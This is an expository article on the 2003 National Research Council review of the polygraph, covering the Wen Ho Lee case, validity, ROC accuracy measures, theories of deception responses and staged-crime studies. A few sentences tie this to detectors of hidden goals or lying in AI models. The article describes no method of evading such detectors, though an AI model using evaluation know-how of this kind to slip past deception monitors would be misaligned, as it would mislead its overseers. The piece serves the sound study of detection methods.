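# The 2003 National Research Council review of the polygraph, and what its standards would ask of detectors of hidden goals in AI models

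## What the review was, and the terms it used

The polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. American police departments use it on suspects and job applicants, and security agencies use it to look for spies among their own staff. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of outside experts reviewed the scientific evidence on whether the method works, focusing mainly on its use in finding spies.

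The committee concluded that polygraph tests about a single known incident can separate liars from truthful people at rates well above chance, though well below perfection, if the examinees aren't trained to beat the test. It found the theory behind the polygraph weak and most of the studies poor, and it judged the test too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen employees. It also worried that a well-prepared spy could defeat the test. Researchers are now building detectors meant to show whether an AI model is lying or hiding a goal, and judging them requires much the same vocabulary.

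### How the study came about

In 1998 US officials found intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the Department of Energy's laboratories. The department already used the polygraph to investigate particular events, but it had never used it to screen staff. It began screening in March 1999 with about 800 people in high-risk programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Congress required the testing by law that autumn and expanded the requirement a year later. The Congressional Research Service reported that the first law covered 13,000 employees, while the National Research Council put the number at about 1,300.

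Many laboratory scientists objected. In *Domenici Wants Review Committee to Weigh Polygraph Benefits to DOE Lab Security*, Senator Pete V. Domenici (2001) said that staff accepted intrusive tests with a scientific basis, such as drug tests, and that the polygraph should meet the same standard.

The suspect in the China investigation was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory. On December 23, 1998, an examiner working for a department contractor gave Lee a polygraph test. In the interview before the test, Lee disclosed a 1988 meeting in a Beijing hotel room. By his later account, a Chinese weapons scientist at the meeting had asked about the detonation system of an American warhead, the W88. Lee said he replied that he did not know. The examiner then asked him four questions, beginning with "Have you ever committed espionage against the United States?", and concluded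 that his denials were not deceptive.

Other people read the same charts differently. In January 1999 supervisors at the department could not reproduce the examiner's result and declined to give an opinion. The FBI's polygraph unit concluded that Lee had not passed. But score sheets that CBS News later published appear to show that three separate reviewers scored Lee as truthful on all four questions. The National Research Council committee described the case in an appendix but did not settle the dispute, noting that nobody can interpret the conflicting accounts without the actual readings. The FBI tested Lee again in February 1999 and scored him deceptive on two questions and inconclusive on two. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, and he pleaded guilty to one.

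According to the committee, the Lee case led Congress to require polygraph screening at the department and indirectly led to the study. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico opposed the expanded testing, and in October 1999 he won approval for a nonbinding amendment. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education and Related Agencies* (1999), gave the Senate's opinion that the National Institutes of Health should arrange for the National Academy of Sciences to study the polygraph as a screening tool. Bingaman's *DOE Agrees to Fund Bingaman-Urged Polygraph Validity Study* (2000) records that he then persuaded the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, to have the department pay $860,000 for the work. Because the agency that ran the testing program also sponsored the review, the unfavorable result is hard to attribute to the sponsor's wishes.

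The department signed the contract in November 2000, according to McSlarrow (2003), in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*, and the committee first met in January 2001. In December 2001, Congress told the department to write new polygraph rules that took account of the study, which was still in progress. The National Academies, the parent bodies of the National Research Council, released the findings on October 8, 2002, though the book is dated 2003.

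Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. Its members included psychologists, statisticians, a neurologist and a law professor. The National Research Council noted in the preface that none of them had done polygraph research. This kept out people with their own results to defend, but it also left the committee dependent on agencies and manufacturers for information, and the committee did not get everything it asked for. The test records of known spies stayed classified, and some manufacturers ignored the committee's requests even when it offered binding promises of secrecy.

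The committee's charge was to "conduct a scientific review of the research on polygraph examinations," in particular for personnel security screening, to look at possible alternatives, and to suggest further research. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, his opening statement at the news conference, stressed that the committee had not specifically assessed the polygraph's validity or usefulness in criminal investigations. This was slightly awkward, because nearly all the usable studies concerned specific incidents, most of them staged crimes, and the committee had to draw conclusions about screening from them. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), the Office of Technology Assessment's report and the main earlier review, had reached much the same conclusions. It held that no single figure could express the polygraph's validity and that research had not established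 its validity for screening.

### What happens in an examination

The polygraph measures bodily responses that practitioners believe are stronger when a person lies. It does not measure lying itself, and practitioners do not claim that it does. Sensors on the body send signals to the machine, which records them on what is called the chart. The examiner compares the responses to relevant questions, which are about the matter under investigation, with the responses to other questions that serve as a baseline.

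Before attaching the sensors, the examiner interviews the person and explains each question so that they both understand it the same way. In some formats, the examiner also chooses the baseline questions based on what the person says. The examiner may also try to convince the person that the machine will detect any lie. In one common demonstration, the person chooses a number or card and denies having chosen it, and the examiner then points to the lie on the chart. In some versions the deck is stacked, so the examiner already knows the answer. The examiner asks more questions after the charting, often about whatever produced a strong response. The committee therefore distinguished the polygraph test, meaning the charting and scoring, from the polygraph examination, meaning the whole encounter. An examination can bring out the truth even if the test contributes nothing. Lee's disclosure about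 the hotel room, for example, came before any charting began.

The National Research Council described three uses of the polygraph. In a specific-incident investigation, the examiner can ask about a known event, for example "Did you plant the bomb that exploded at location X on June 12?" In employee screening, nobody suspects the examinee of any particular act, so the questions have to be general, such as "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?" In pre-employment screening, the employer wants to know what an applicant will do in a future job, but the examiner can only ask about past acts of a different kind, such as drug use, so someone has to infer future behavior from those acts.

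There are also three main question formats, and they rest on different reasoning:

- The relevant-irrelevant test sets a question such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" beside a neutral one such as "Is today Monday?" Examiners take a stronger response to the first as a sign of deception. An obvious difficulty is that an accusation of bank robbery may alarm an innocent person too.
- The comparison question test tries to meet that difficulty with baseline questions that should worry almost everybody, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" The assumption is that truthful people will react more to this question than to the relevant one, which they can answer with an easy mind, and that guilty people will react more to the relevant one. The Department of Energy's screening test was of this type.
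- The concealed information test does not ask whether the person did anything. The examiner reads out several possible details of the event, only one of them true. In a burglary the question might be where the burglar got in: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone who knows nothing of the burglary has no reason to react most to the true answer, and with five equally plausible options would do so by luck about one time in five. Over three such questions the chance of doing so every time falls to 1 in 125.

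The concealed information test has the clearest logic, but it requires an event whose details the investigators know and the public does not. Ordinary security screening involves no such event, so examiners have to use the other formats.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability means that a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A polygraph test has test-retest reliability if a second examination of the same person gives the same result, and inter-rater reliability if different examiners score the same chart the same way. The Lee case was a failure of inter-rater reliability. A test can be perfectly reliable and still be useless for detecting lies, as a machine that consistently measured nervousness would be.

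A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The National Research Council distinguished two kinds of validity. Criterion validity, which it also called accuracy, is how well the results match the truth. Construct validity is how well a supported theory explains why the test works. In one common theory of the polygraph, lying causes psychological arousal, which causes physical arousal, which appears on the chart and raises the score. Construct validity requires evidence for each of these steps.

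The committee explained the difference using the X-ray machines that screen luggage at airports. Such a machine is reliable if the same items show up on a second pass, if two operators pick out the same items from one image, and if turning the suitcase on its side makes no difference. It is accurate if operators in a series of trials correctly identify both dangerous and harmless objects. Its construct validity comes from an understanding of how different materials appear in X-ray images, which gives grounds for expecting the machine to reveal a weapon disguised in a new way. Accuracy figures alone don't provide those grounds, because a machine could score very well in trials that included no disguised weapons and still miss the first one it scanned. This is the committee's main reason for wanting a theory as well as evidence of accuracy. It accepted that a test with weak theory behind it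 might still have practical value in settings where its accuracy is known.

Measuring accuracy requires a criterion, an agreed account of the right answer. For a specific incident, the criterion is clear in principle, though investigators may never learn who did it. In screening, it can be unclear even to the examinee. The committee imagined two employees asked whether they have given classified information to unauthorized people. One remembers failing to wrap a classified report properly for a one-minute trip outside a secure area, and reacts. The other gives such things no thought. Whether the first employee's "no" is a lie depends on what the question was meant to cover, and the committee saw no sign of stable agreement on that in any agency using polygraph screening.

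Judging validity also requires a baseline, and the committee considered random guessing too lenient for most practical purposes. It preferred something like the placebo in a drug trial. The examiner and the examinee would both believe in the polygraph, but the chart would come from someone else. If examiners made no more correct judgments with the real chart than with the false one, the physiological measurements would be adding nothing. The committee found no study that had made this comparison.

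The review distinguished all of this from utility, meaning benefits such as confessions and deterrence. Even a test with no validity can produce these benefits for as long as people believe it works.

### Measuring accuracy

The committee measured accuracy using signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists had developed for radar and sonar during and after the Second World War. One committee member, John Swets, had written much of the literature on applying the theory to diagnostic tests. In this theory, a test yields a score, and somebody must choose a threshold, the cutoff that determines which scores count as deceptive. Two proportions then describe the results. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive examinees whom the test classes as deceptive, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful examinees whom it classes as deceptive. The committee often used specificity,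 the share of truthful examinees who pass, which is one minus the false positive rate.

A stricter threshold catches more deceptive examinees but also flags more truthful ones. The committee illustrated this with a hypothetical test of middling quality. At a "friendly" threshold, the test catches 50 percent of deceptive examinees and flags 12 percent of truthful ones. At a "balanced" threshold, it catches 72.5 percent and flags 27.5 percent, and at a "suspicious" threshold, it catches 88 percent and flags 50 percent. The test is the same at all three thresholds, and choosing among them is a policy decision.

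The committee found little awareness of this among the agencies it talked to and suspected that examiners shift their thresholds without noticing. It cited a 1981 experiment in which six interpreters rated the charts of 15 guilty and 15 innocent participants in a staged crime on an eight-step scale of confidence. If all six had used the same step as their cutoff, the most cautious interpreter would have flagged 27 percent of the innocent participants and the most suspicious 76 percent. Differences that large may partly explain why two experts reach opposite verdicts on the same chart.

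Comparing tests fairly therefore requires a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. Guessing produces a straight diagonal, because someone who calls 80 percent of people deceptive at random will catch 80 percent of the liars and flag 80 percent of the truthful. A better test's curve bows toward the top left corner, where sensitivity is perfect and there are no false positives. The accuracy index, A, is the area under the curve. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1.0 for a perfect test, and 0.8 for the hypothetical test with the three thresholds. Papers on AI usually call this area AUC or AUROC.

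A is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive examinee scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one, if higher scores mean stronger signs of deception. Polygraph examiners' own scales often run the other way, with negative totals indicating deception. An A of 0.9 does not mean that the test is correct 90 percent of the time.

Suppose four deceptive examinees score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four truthful ones score 5, 4, 2 and 1. There are 16 ways to pair a deceptive examinee with a truthful one, and the deceptive one scores higher in all but two, where the 3 is paired with the 5 or the 4. A is the proportion of pairs in which the deceptive examinee scores higher, so it is 14/16, or 0.875. Now suppose there are 400 truthful examinees instead of four, with 100 at each of the same four scores. A stays the same, but the percentage of correct verdicts can change because it depends on the ratio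 of truthful to deceptive examinees.

| Examinees | Scores above this count as deceptive | Deceptive examinees caught | Truthful examinees flagged | Verdicts correct | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 deceptive, 4 truthful | 8 | 1 | 0 | 62.5% | 0.875 |
| 4 deceptive, 4 truthful | 2 | 4 | 2 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 4 deceptive, 400 truthful | 8 | 1 | 0 | 99.3% | 0.875 |
| 4 deceptive, 400 truthful | 2 | 4 | 200 | 50.5% | 0.875 |

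The test with the highest figure in the "correct" column misses three of the four liars. An examiner who passed all 404 people without looking at a chart would score 99 percent. Percent correct depends on the threshold and on the base rate, which is the share of people tested who really are deceptive, and it combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. It is also easy to inflate, because polygraph examiners may call a chart inconclusive, and one who does so in every hard case and then leaves those cases out of the count will look very accurate. In nine data sets from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of charts without a verdict ranged from zero to 50 percent. The National Research Council chose A because it is largely free of these problems.

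A cannot show how likely a positive result is to be correct in a given population. For that the committee used the false positive index, the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person correctly flagged. With the lower threshold, the index is 2/4, or 0.5, in the small group above and 200/4, or 50, in the large group. The probability that a flagged person is deceptive equals 1 divided by (1 plus the index), so it drops from about 67 percent in the small group to about 2 percent in the large one, although the test and the threshold are the same.

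## Does theory give reason to expect the test to work?

Fienberg's committee considered a theory especially important for a test meant to find spies, because researchers can't recruit a few hundred working spies to try it on. Good results with students who lie about a staged theft show only that the polygraph works for people like those students in situations like that one. It might be less accurate for real crimes, coached liars, or general questions about espionage. Researchers can test some of these variations but never all of them, and they could use a well-supported theory to judge which are likely to matter.

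Psychologists trust some tests that were built by trial and error, without any theory. The committee accepted this, but only for tests with a solid record of correct results among people like those now taking them. Polygraph screening has no such record for spies, saboteurs or terrorists and probably never will. The committee added that existing knowledge gives specific reasons to doubt the test with some people, and that research had not resolved those doubts. The missing record seems close to decisive against screening, but it matters less in ordinary police work, where investigators could in principle build up a record from solved cases.

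### From the lie to the verdict

An examiner who calls someone deceptive is relying on five links between the lie and the verdict.

1. **Lie to psychological state.** Lying has to produce a state of mind that telling the truth does not. The committee found no staged-crime study that had independently verified what the comparison question test assumes about how its two kinds of question affect liars and truthful people.
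2. **State to bodily response.** Polygraph researchers originally relied on the physiologist Walter Cannon's idea that strong emotion arouses the whole body for fight or flight. Later studies found only weak correlations between different signs of arousal. In some tasks, heart rate and skin conductance even move in opposite directions, and people differ in how they respond to the same stress.
3. **Response to measurement.** Several different mechanisms can produce the same change in heart rate, and the polygraph does not distinguish them. Some machines still displayed skin resistance, although researchers had known for decades that skin conductance was more informative. Some manufacturers would not reveal exactly what their equipment measured.
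4. **Measurement to score.** The score has to preserve whatever part of the recording is related to deception. Some common scoring systems simply give each channel equal weight. A team at Johns Hopkins University built a computerized score by searching 10,000 features of the signals for useful ones, apparently without using physiological knowledge to choose among them.
5. **Score to verdict.** Experiments measure how often liars react strongly, but an examiner needs to know how often people who react strongly are liars. As in the earlier example with 404 examinees, the two figures can be far apart. Lawyers call the confusion of these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy.

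A detector that infers deception from an AI model's internal activity depends on a similar chain.

The inference from score to deception also fails if something other than deception can produce the same score, and the committee found very little research on that possibility. John F. Shepard had raised a similar concern in a December 1917 letter about the work of William Marston, an early lie-detection researcher. He objected that bodily changes are a sign of "something doing" in a person but not of any particular kind of activity.

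### Why liars might react more

Polygraph researchers have proposed several theories about the first two links. All of them predict that liars will react more to relevant questions, but under some conditions they predict the same of truthful people.

According to conflict theory, a person who lies has a lifelong habit of answering questions straightforwardly but also a reason to deny the truth. The conflict between these two tendencies produces a larger reaction than either would alone. However, people in experiments have reacted to the critical items even when they gave no spoken answer. A truthful person can also experience conflict, for instance with an examiner who keeps returning to the same question.

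Conditioned response theory holds that people learn as they grow up to associate lying with emotion, so a question that calls for a lie triggers that emotion. In another version, a serious crime is so upsetting that a single experience creates the association, and later reminders of it produce a weaker form of the original reaction. But innocent people can learn such associations too. The victim of a violent crime may react strongly to a question about it while answering truthfully, and so may someone who once suffered from a false accusation. A lie about something trivial may also produce very little reaction.

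Examiners have traditionally explained the reaction by psychological set theory, according to which liars fear the consequences of being caught. They react more to relevant questions because more depends on those answers. This suggests that the polygraph should work better in real investigations than in laboratories, where little is at stake. But innocent suspects may fear a mistaken result, and the same questions would provoke that fear.

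Arousal theory explains polygraph reactions by how stimulating an item is to the person, without appealing to fear or guilt. Some of the evidence comes from card tests. In a 1967 study, the card a person had chosen stood out on the chart when they denied choosing any card, so that their answer about the chosen card was the only lie. It also stood out when they claimed to have chosen every card, so that the same answer was the only true one. The reaction therefore depended on which card they had chosen, not on whether they were lying. By the same reasoning, innocent weapons scientists may react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft, simply because the accusation of espionage is more threatening.

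In 1977 the Israeli psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar proposed dichotomization theory, which adds habituation, the weakening of a response as a stimulus repeats. People sort items into relevant and neutral, and their responses to the two categories weaken separately. If a list contains one relevant item and four neutral ones, responses to the neutral items weaken sooner because there are more of them, so the relevant item stands out. This does not require a lie either, and an item that matters to an innocent person for private reasons could stand out in the same way.

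The committee found no study that had tested these theories against one another. The theories have different implications for how well laboratory results carry over to real cases. If fear of detection drives the reaction, higher stakes should make liars easier to identify, but if fear of false accusation can drive it as well, higher stakes should also produce more false positives. The committee concluded that theory gave no clear guidance on whether laboratory experiments understate or overstate accuracy in the field.

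### Orienting theory and the odds of a false alarm

An orienting response is an automatic reaction to something new or personally significant. Ivan Pavlov described it in dogs, and people show it when they hear their own name at a noisy party. The heart typically slows and skin conductance rises. The psychologist David Lykken based the concealed information test partly on this idea. On this account, a burglar who got in through a bathroom window reacts to the words "bathroom window" because they name the way in, whether or not the burglar says anything.

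Fienberg's committee thought orienting theory somewhat more plausible than the theories behind the comparison question test. General nervousness should not single out the true option, and one can calculate how often an innocent person would react most strongly to it by luck. The earlier burglary example had three questions with five options each. With five such questions, the chance of doing so every time is:

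(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125 = 0.00032

The chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the true option on all five questions is about 3 in 10,000. This assumes that all the options seem equally plausible to an innocent person and that reactions to one question don't affect reactions to the next. If the true options were more plausible than the others, so that innocent people reacted most strongly to them half the time, the chance would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 in 100. That is nearly a hundred times higher, so the low error rate depends heavily on well-chosen options.

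The committee identified other limits. If a murderer used a nickel-plated revolver, a suspect who owns an unregistered pistol of another kind might react to several questions about handguns without knowing anything about the murder. An examiner who knows the right answers might unintentionally reveal them. And because orienting responses weaken with repetition, a well-prepared guilty person might show little reaction.

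The Defense Department's polygraph institute also used orienting theory to justify the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, a comparison question test that the Department of Energy used for screening. According to this theory, a strong reaction means that the question is significant to the examinee, but not necessarily that the examinee is lying, so examiners report "significant responding" instead of deception.

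The committee did "not take very seriously" this justification, because it conflicts with what examiners do. They go through the questions with the examinee beforehand, which should reduce the difference in orienting responses. They choose comparison questions that provoke a reaction, whereas a test of orienting would probably use bland ones. Such a test would also ask about espionage in several ways, to separate orienting from other reactions. A question about espionage is also likely to be significant to anyone whose job depends on a security clearance, whether or not that person is a spy.

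### Stigma and expectation

The theories also explain little about how the examiner and the examinee affect each other. Fienberg's committee raised two concerns based on research in social psychology.

One was stigma, meaning membership in a group that society devalues. The committee's examples included having once been suspected of espionage. In experiments unrelated to lie detection, researchers attached blood pressure cuffs and other sensors to volunteers and gave them tasks, usually with another person. Both the stigmatized people and those interacting with them showed cardiovascular signs of threat. The signs appeared during the tasks but not at rest, which suggests that stigma could affect reactions to difficult questions more than reactions to easy ones. The committee noted that the experiments closely resembled polygraph examinations, except that nobody asked the volunteers to lie.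 It inferred that truthful members of stigmatized groups might fail the test more often.

Fienberg's committee found only two polygraph studies that compared accuracy by race, and neither reported a significant effect. One covered 40 charts, and the other covered 375 tests by trainee examiners. The second study's author also mentioned an earlier set of 1,141 training examinations, in which false positives were significantly more common among the 81 truthful African American examinees than among the 320 truthful white ones. No research report on those examinations was available, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this result.

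The other concern was that examiners' expectations might influence the result. An examiner who expects a lie may ask the question in a more hostile way and so cause the reaction that counts as evidence of lying. In screening, the opposite error is also possible. Examiners at the Department of Energy reasonably expected to meet almost no spies, so their questioning might be too relaxed to provoke a reaction from a real one. Unlike a shift in the threshold, an examiner's expectations can change A, because the examiner's behavior alters the examinee's bodily responses.

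The evidence on expectations was also thin. In one study, expectations affected how examiners scored charts that had previously been inconclusive, but not how they scored clear ones. Only one study created expectations before the examination began. It found no effect, but with just 28 examinations, it could easily have missed a real effect.

Fienberg's committee called the theoretical rationale for the polygraph "quite weak" and found no serious effort at construct validation. It still saw some reason in basic psychophysiology to expect the polygraph to have diagnostic value, at least with examinees who know little about the test. But states other than deception produce the same responses, which suggested a limit on accuracy that better instruments would not remove. The committee attributed the lack of progress mainly to how the government organized the research. Agencies that already believed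 in the polygraph funded most of the work, and they wanted practical improvements more than basic science.

### Replies from polygraph researchers

Some members of the profession have since conceded part of this. In *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, Nelson (2015), then president of the American Polygraph Association, called psychological set a scientifically unsatisfactory explanation. It cannot account for the success of "directed lie" tests, in which the examiner tells the examinee to lie on the comparison questions. It also does not adequately explain why the polygraph works with psychopaths, who are slow to learn fear.

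Nelson preferred an account based on "differential salience," in which questions matter more or less to people depending on whether they are lying, and their reactions come from some combination of thought, emotion and conditioning. Nelson considered this account testable. Its claim that liars and truthful people react differently is easy to test, but that is a claim about accuracy. It is hard to think of a result that would rule out some combination of thought, emotion and conditioning as the cause.

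Palmatier and Rovner made a more ambitious attempt in *Credibility assessment* (2015). They argued that preliminary process theory, a relative of orienting theory, explains both the comparison question test and the concealed information test, and offered the theory as evidence of construct validity. Glomb (2026) outlines the argument in *Toward a New Paradigm in Deception Detection*. The more significant a question is to someone, the stronger the orienting response. Truthful people find the comparison questions more significant, while liars find the relevant ones more so. On this account, the polygraph records a sign of attention, not of deception as such.

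In *Preliminary Process Theory does not validate the Comparison Question Test*, Ben-Shakhar, Gamer and colleagues (2015) answered that research on a theory does not validate a test unless one specifies how the research connects to the test. They also argued that the theory cannot explain the differences in heart rate found with both kinds of test. In their view, no theory could make up for the comparison question test's lack of proper controls and standardization. In *Cognitive and emotional aspects of polygraph diagnostic procedures*, Elaad (2015) concluded that researchers should apply theories to the two tests separately.

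The missing connection seems the most serious of these problems. Palmatier and Rovner assume that an innocent employee will find a question about petty theft more significant than one about espionage, but they need to explain why. Their case would be stronger if polygraph experiments confirmed a prediction that follows from preliminary process theory but not from the older orienting theory.

Glomb adds an objection based on habituation. Orienting responses are fundamentally reactions to novelty, but examiners review the questions in advance and then repeat them over several charts. If orienting were the only mechanism, the reactions should decline quickly, yet they often persist. Glomb also objects that replacing "salience" with "significance" does not explain how a person decides what is significant.

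Glomb's alternative is the component process model, a theory of emotion by the psychologist Klaus Scherer. It holds that people evaluate an event in a fixed order, assessing first whether it matters to their goals, then whether it helps or obstructs them, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their standards. In Glomb's account, liars see a relevant question as a threat they can't control, which produces a strong bodily response. Truthful people see the same question as a chance to clear themselves, but a comparison question about past wrongdoing conflicts with their view of themselves as moral.

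This model is more specific than the earlier accounts, and Glomb proposes experiments to test it, such as varying the penalty for failing or the moral threat in the comparison questions, but so far it remains a proposal. Glomb acknowledges that the model does not fully explain how an evaluation becomes a bodily response, and that uncertainty or self-conscious emotions could produce the same reactions as a lie. The model also assumes that truthful people find relevant questions relatively unthreatening, and the committee found no independent verification of this assumption in staged-crime studies.

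### Later work on the concealed information test

Researchers have made more theoretical progress on the concealed information test, partly because they have compared rival explanations. People who recognize a critical item typically show a larger skin conductance response, reduced breathing and a slower heart rate, according to *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition* (2024). Orienting theory attributes this pattern to the item's significance, while arousal inhibition theory attributes at least part of it to the person's effort to suppress a reaction.

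Orienting and inhibition may each explain different measurements. *Unraveling the roles of orienting and inhibition in the Concealed Information Test* (klein Selle, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) summarizes earlier results in which skin conductance reflected orienting, while breathing and heart rate reflected attempts to inhibit arousal. These results support the committee's point that the polygraph's channels do not all measure one underlying state, and they raise doubts about scores that simply add the channels together. They also suggest that part of the signal depends on how hard the examinee tries to hide a reaction, which could differ a good deal between a nervous student and a trained agent. *Hide or seek* (klein Selle, Agari and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) separated the decision to conceal information from the attempt to do so in an experiment with 38 students, and reported that bodily responses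 reflected both.

klein Selle and Ben-Shakhar (2023), in *A new theoretical perspective on concealed information detection*, agree with the committee that scientific validity requires an understanding of mechanisms as well as successful experiments. They propose that voluntary orienting, and not the involuntary kind, influences the results, and that explanations based on motivation and emotion are compatible with orienting theory. The mechanism is still unsettled. In their chapter *Concealed Information Test*, klein Selle, Verschuere and Ben-Shakhar wrote that even after six decades of research the exact theoretical basis "remain[s] to be elucidated."

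In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the literature published since the committee's report and found that its conclusions still stood. Both had already criticized the comparison question test in print, and Ben-Shakhar has spent decades developing theories of the rival format, so they are not neutral. But writers closer to the profession describe the theory similarly. Nelson, who has ties to a polygraph manufacturer, warned against specifying the examinee's emotions or thoughts until better evidence exists. Glomb, writing in a polygraph journal in 2026, still describes the field's main theories as descriptive labels that cannot predict results.

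The committee's complaint therefore still applies, almost unchanged, to comparison question tests. It applies less to concealed information tests, because researchers now study their mechanism directly, though they have not agreed on what it is. Examiners cannot use these tests in routine security screening, however, so this progress does little there.

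## Laboratory experiments with staged crimes

Fienberg's committee could not determine the polygraph's accuracy from theory, so it had to rely on studies that measured it. Most of the usable studies were laboratory experiments in which volunteers acted out a crime and then denied it. The main advantage of this design is that the researchers know for certain who is lying.

### A typical experiment

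Honts and Reavy (2009) describe an unusually large but otherwise typical experiment in *Effects of Comparison Question Type and Between Test Stimulation on the Validity*. They recruited 250 people through Craigslist and paid them $15 an hour. They turned away anyone who was pregnant, took medication for a heart condition, high blood pressure or a psychological disorder, or had taken a polygraph test before.

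Each participant watched a video explaining that the study might involve stealing money, signed a consent form and drew a sealed envelope that led to further instructions. Guilty participants walked to a specified office in another building, took an envelope taped to its door, removed the $20 bill from it and hid the bill on themselves. Innocent participants delivered an envelope to the same door. Everyone then returned for a polygraph test, and anyone who passed would receive a $20 bonus.

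The examiners did not know who had taken the money. They followed ordinary practice, including the demonstration in which participants lie about a chosen number, and they told every participant that this lie had produced a distinct reaction. The test itself included three relevant questions and three comparison questions.

An experienced examiner who did not know the participants' assignments prepared the recordings, and a computer program scored them. A total of −6 or lower counted as deceptive, +6 or higher as truthful, and anything between as inconclusive. For the published account, *The Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, Honts and Reavy had an experienced examiner score the data without knowing who was guilty.

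The program classed 110 of the 125 guilty participants (88 percent) and 39 of the 125 innocent ones (31 percent) as deceptive. The examiners' experience made no detectable difference, although one had 32 years of practice and two were undergraduates. Discussing the questions with participants between repetitions may have mattered more. The program flagged 23 percent of innocent participants when examiners did this and 40 percent when they did not. This effect was only just statistically significant, so it may be partly due to chance.

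Experiments on the concealed information test need a crime with details that only the guilty will learn. In *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test are less affected by depth*, participants had to find a key in an office, unlock a desk drawer and steal a CD. The instructions did not mention the critical details, so participants learned them only by carrying out the theft. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a professional examiner used four sets of items to test people about a staged theft. Each set had an opening buffer item, four neutral items and one true item, such as a photograph of the lecturer among photographs of unrelated people.

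### How the committee chose its studies

The committee found 217 reports of 194 separate studies. It had asked government agencies, polygraph websites and researchers on all sides of the controversy for material. It also accepted unpublished work, partly to limit the bias that arises when journals favor positive results. As Fienberg's committee explained in an appendix, its staff then applied six criteria:

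1. The report described the questions, measurements, equipment and scoring well enough for someone else to repeat the examination.
2. The researchers had a way of establishing the truth other than the polygraph result. In an experiment, they could assign guilt themselves. In real cases, the committee accepted confessions, court decisions and the judgment of panels who had not seen the polygraph result.
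3. The study included both guilty and innocent people, or had the same people give both truthful and deceptive answers to very similar questions.
4. The report gave enough information to calculate accuracy. A study failed if it discarded inconclusive charts without reporting them.
5. The people scoring the charts did not know who was guilty, or the scoring method left no room for judgment.
6. In an experiment, the researchers assigned guilt and innocence appropriately. They could do this at random, compare the same person's truthful and deceptive answers, or tempt people to cheat and let them choose.

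The staff passed 102 studies to the committee. Of these, 61 clearly met the criteria, and the other 41 were borderline or had some feature of special interest. After a closer reading, the committee decided that 74 studies qualified and admitted 6 more that failed a single criterion.

The committee then removed duplicates and studies whose data could mislead readers about accuracy. Some had fewer than five guilty or fewer than five innocent examinees. Others reported only verdicts based on the average of several examiners' scores, a method that the committee believed nobody used in practice and that often exaggerates accuracy. The committee also dropped concealed information studies that tested only people who had the information, because their accuracy estimates relied on assumptions about how people without it would react. This left 57 studies, 50 of them from laboratories.

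The committee thought few of these 57 studies were good enough to win funding from the main US science agencies. Its members rated the studies from 1 (best) to 5. Only 18 percent averaged 2 or better for the soundness of their methods, and only 9 percent for their overall importance to the field, a rating that took account of how closely an experiment resembled real testing.

Fienberg's committee declined to do a meta-analysis, the common practice of statistically combining studies into a single estimate. The studies differed in their equipment, scoring, interviewing and examinees, and there were too few good ones of each type to work out how much each difference mattered. A combined figure would therefore not have described any identifiable group of people or kind of test. The committee also saw little use in a precise average for specific-incident tests, because its main task was to judge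 screening. Instead, it reported the median and the middle half of the results and gave little weight to the extremes.

### What the laboratory studies found

The laboratory studies yielded 52 datasets covering 3,099 examinations. According to Fienberg's committee, the median A was 0.86, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.81 to 0.91. The typical dataset had 48 examinees, and only five had 100 or more. Almost all the studies reported verdicts instead of detailed scores, so the committee usually had to estimate each ROC curve from one or two points.

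The later experiment by Honts and Reavy illustrates what an A of 0.86 means. Guilty participants scored about −23 on average and innocent participants about +16, with a standard deviation of about 25.5 in each group. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, these figures imply an A of about 0.86, the committee's median. Yet the program was correct for only 79 percent of the participants who received a verdict.

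The results varied widely between studies. On a symmetrical ROC curve, a test with an A of 0.86 catches about 60 percent of liars when it wrongly flags 10 percent of truthful people. In the studies with a false positive rate near 10 percent, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent. In those with a false positive rate of 30 percent, sensitivity ranged from roughly 64 to 100 percent.

Chance explains part of this variation. In a study with 24 guilty participants and a true sensitivity of 60 percent, chance alone will usually put the measured sensitivity between 40 and 80 percent, but it will almost never produce 100 percent. The committee concluded that the studies differed by more than chance would explain, but it had little success in finding out why. Accuracy showed no relationship with sample size, source of funding or the committee's own quality ratings. An agency that uses the polygraph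 therefore cannot tell whether its own tests resemble the best studies or the worst.

Accuracy tended to be slightly lower in newer studies than in older ones. Computerized scoring was noticeably more accurate than human scoring only on the charts that developers had used to train the programs.

Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests, with a median A of 0.88 across 13 tests, compared with 0.85 across 37. The difference was not statistically significant, and the averages were closer together than the medians. The committee called the evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive."

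A meta-analysis by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad covered 80 laboratory studies of the concealed information test, with 5,198 participants. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports that the average effect was 1.55 standard deviations across all the studies and 2.1 in those with staged crimes. If the scores follow bell curves, these effects correspond to values of A of about 0.86 and 0.93. However, many of the studies had no comparison group of people without concealed information, and the committee excluded such studies for that reason.

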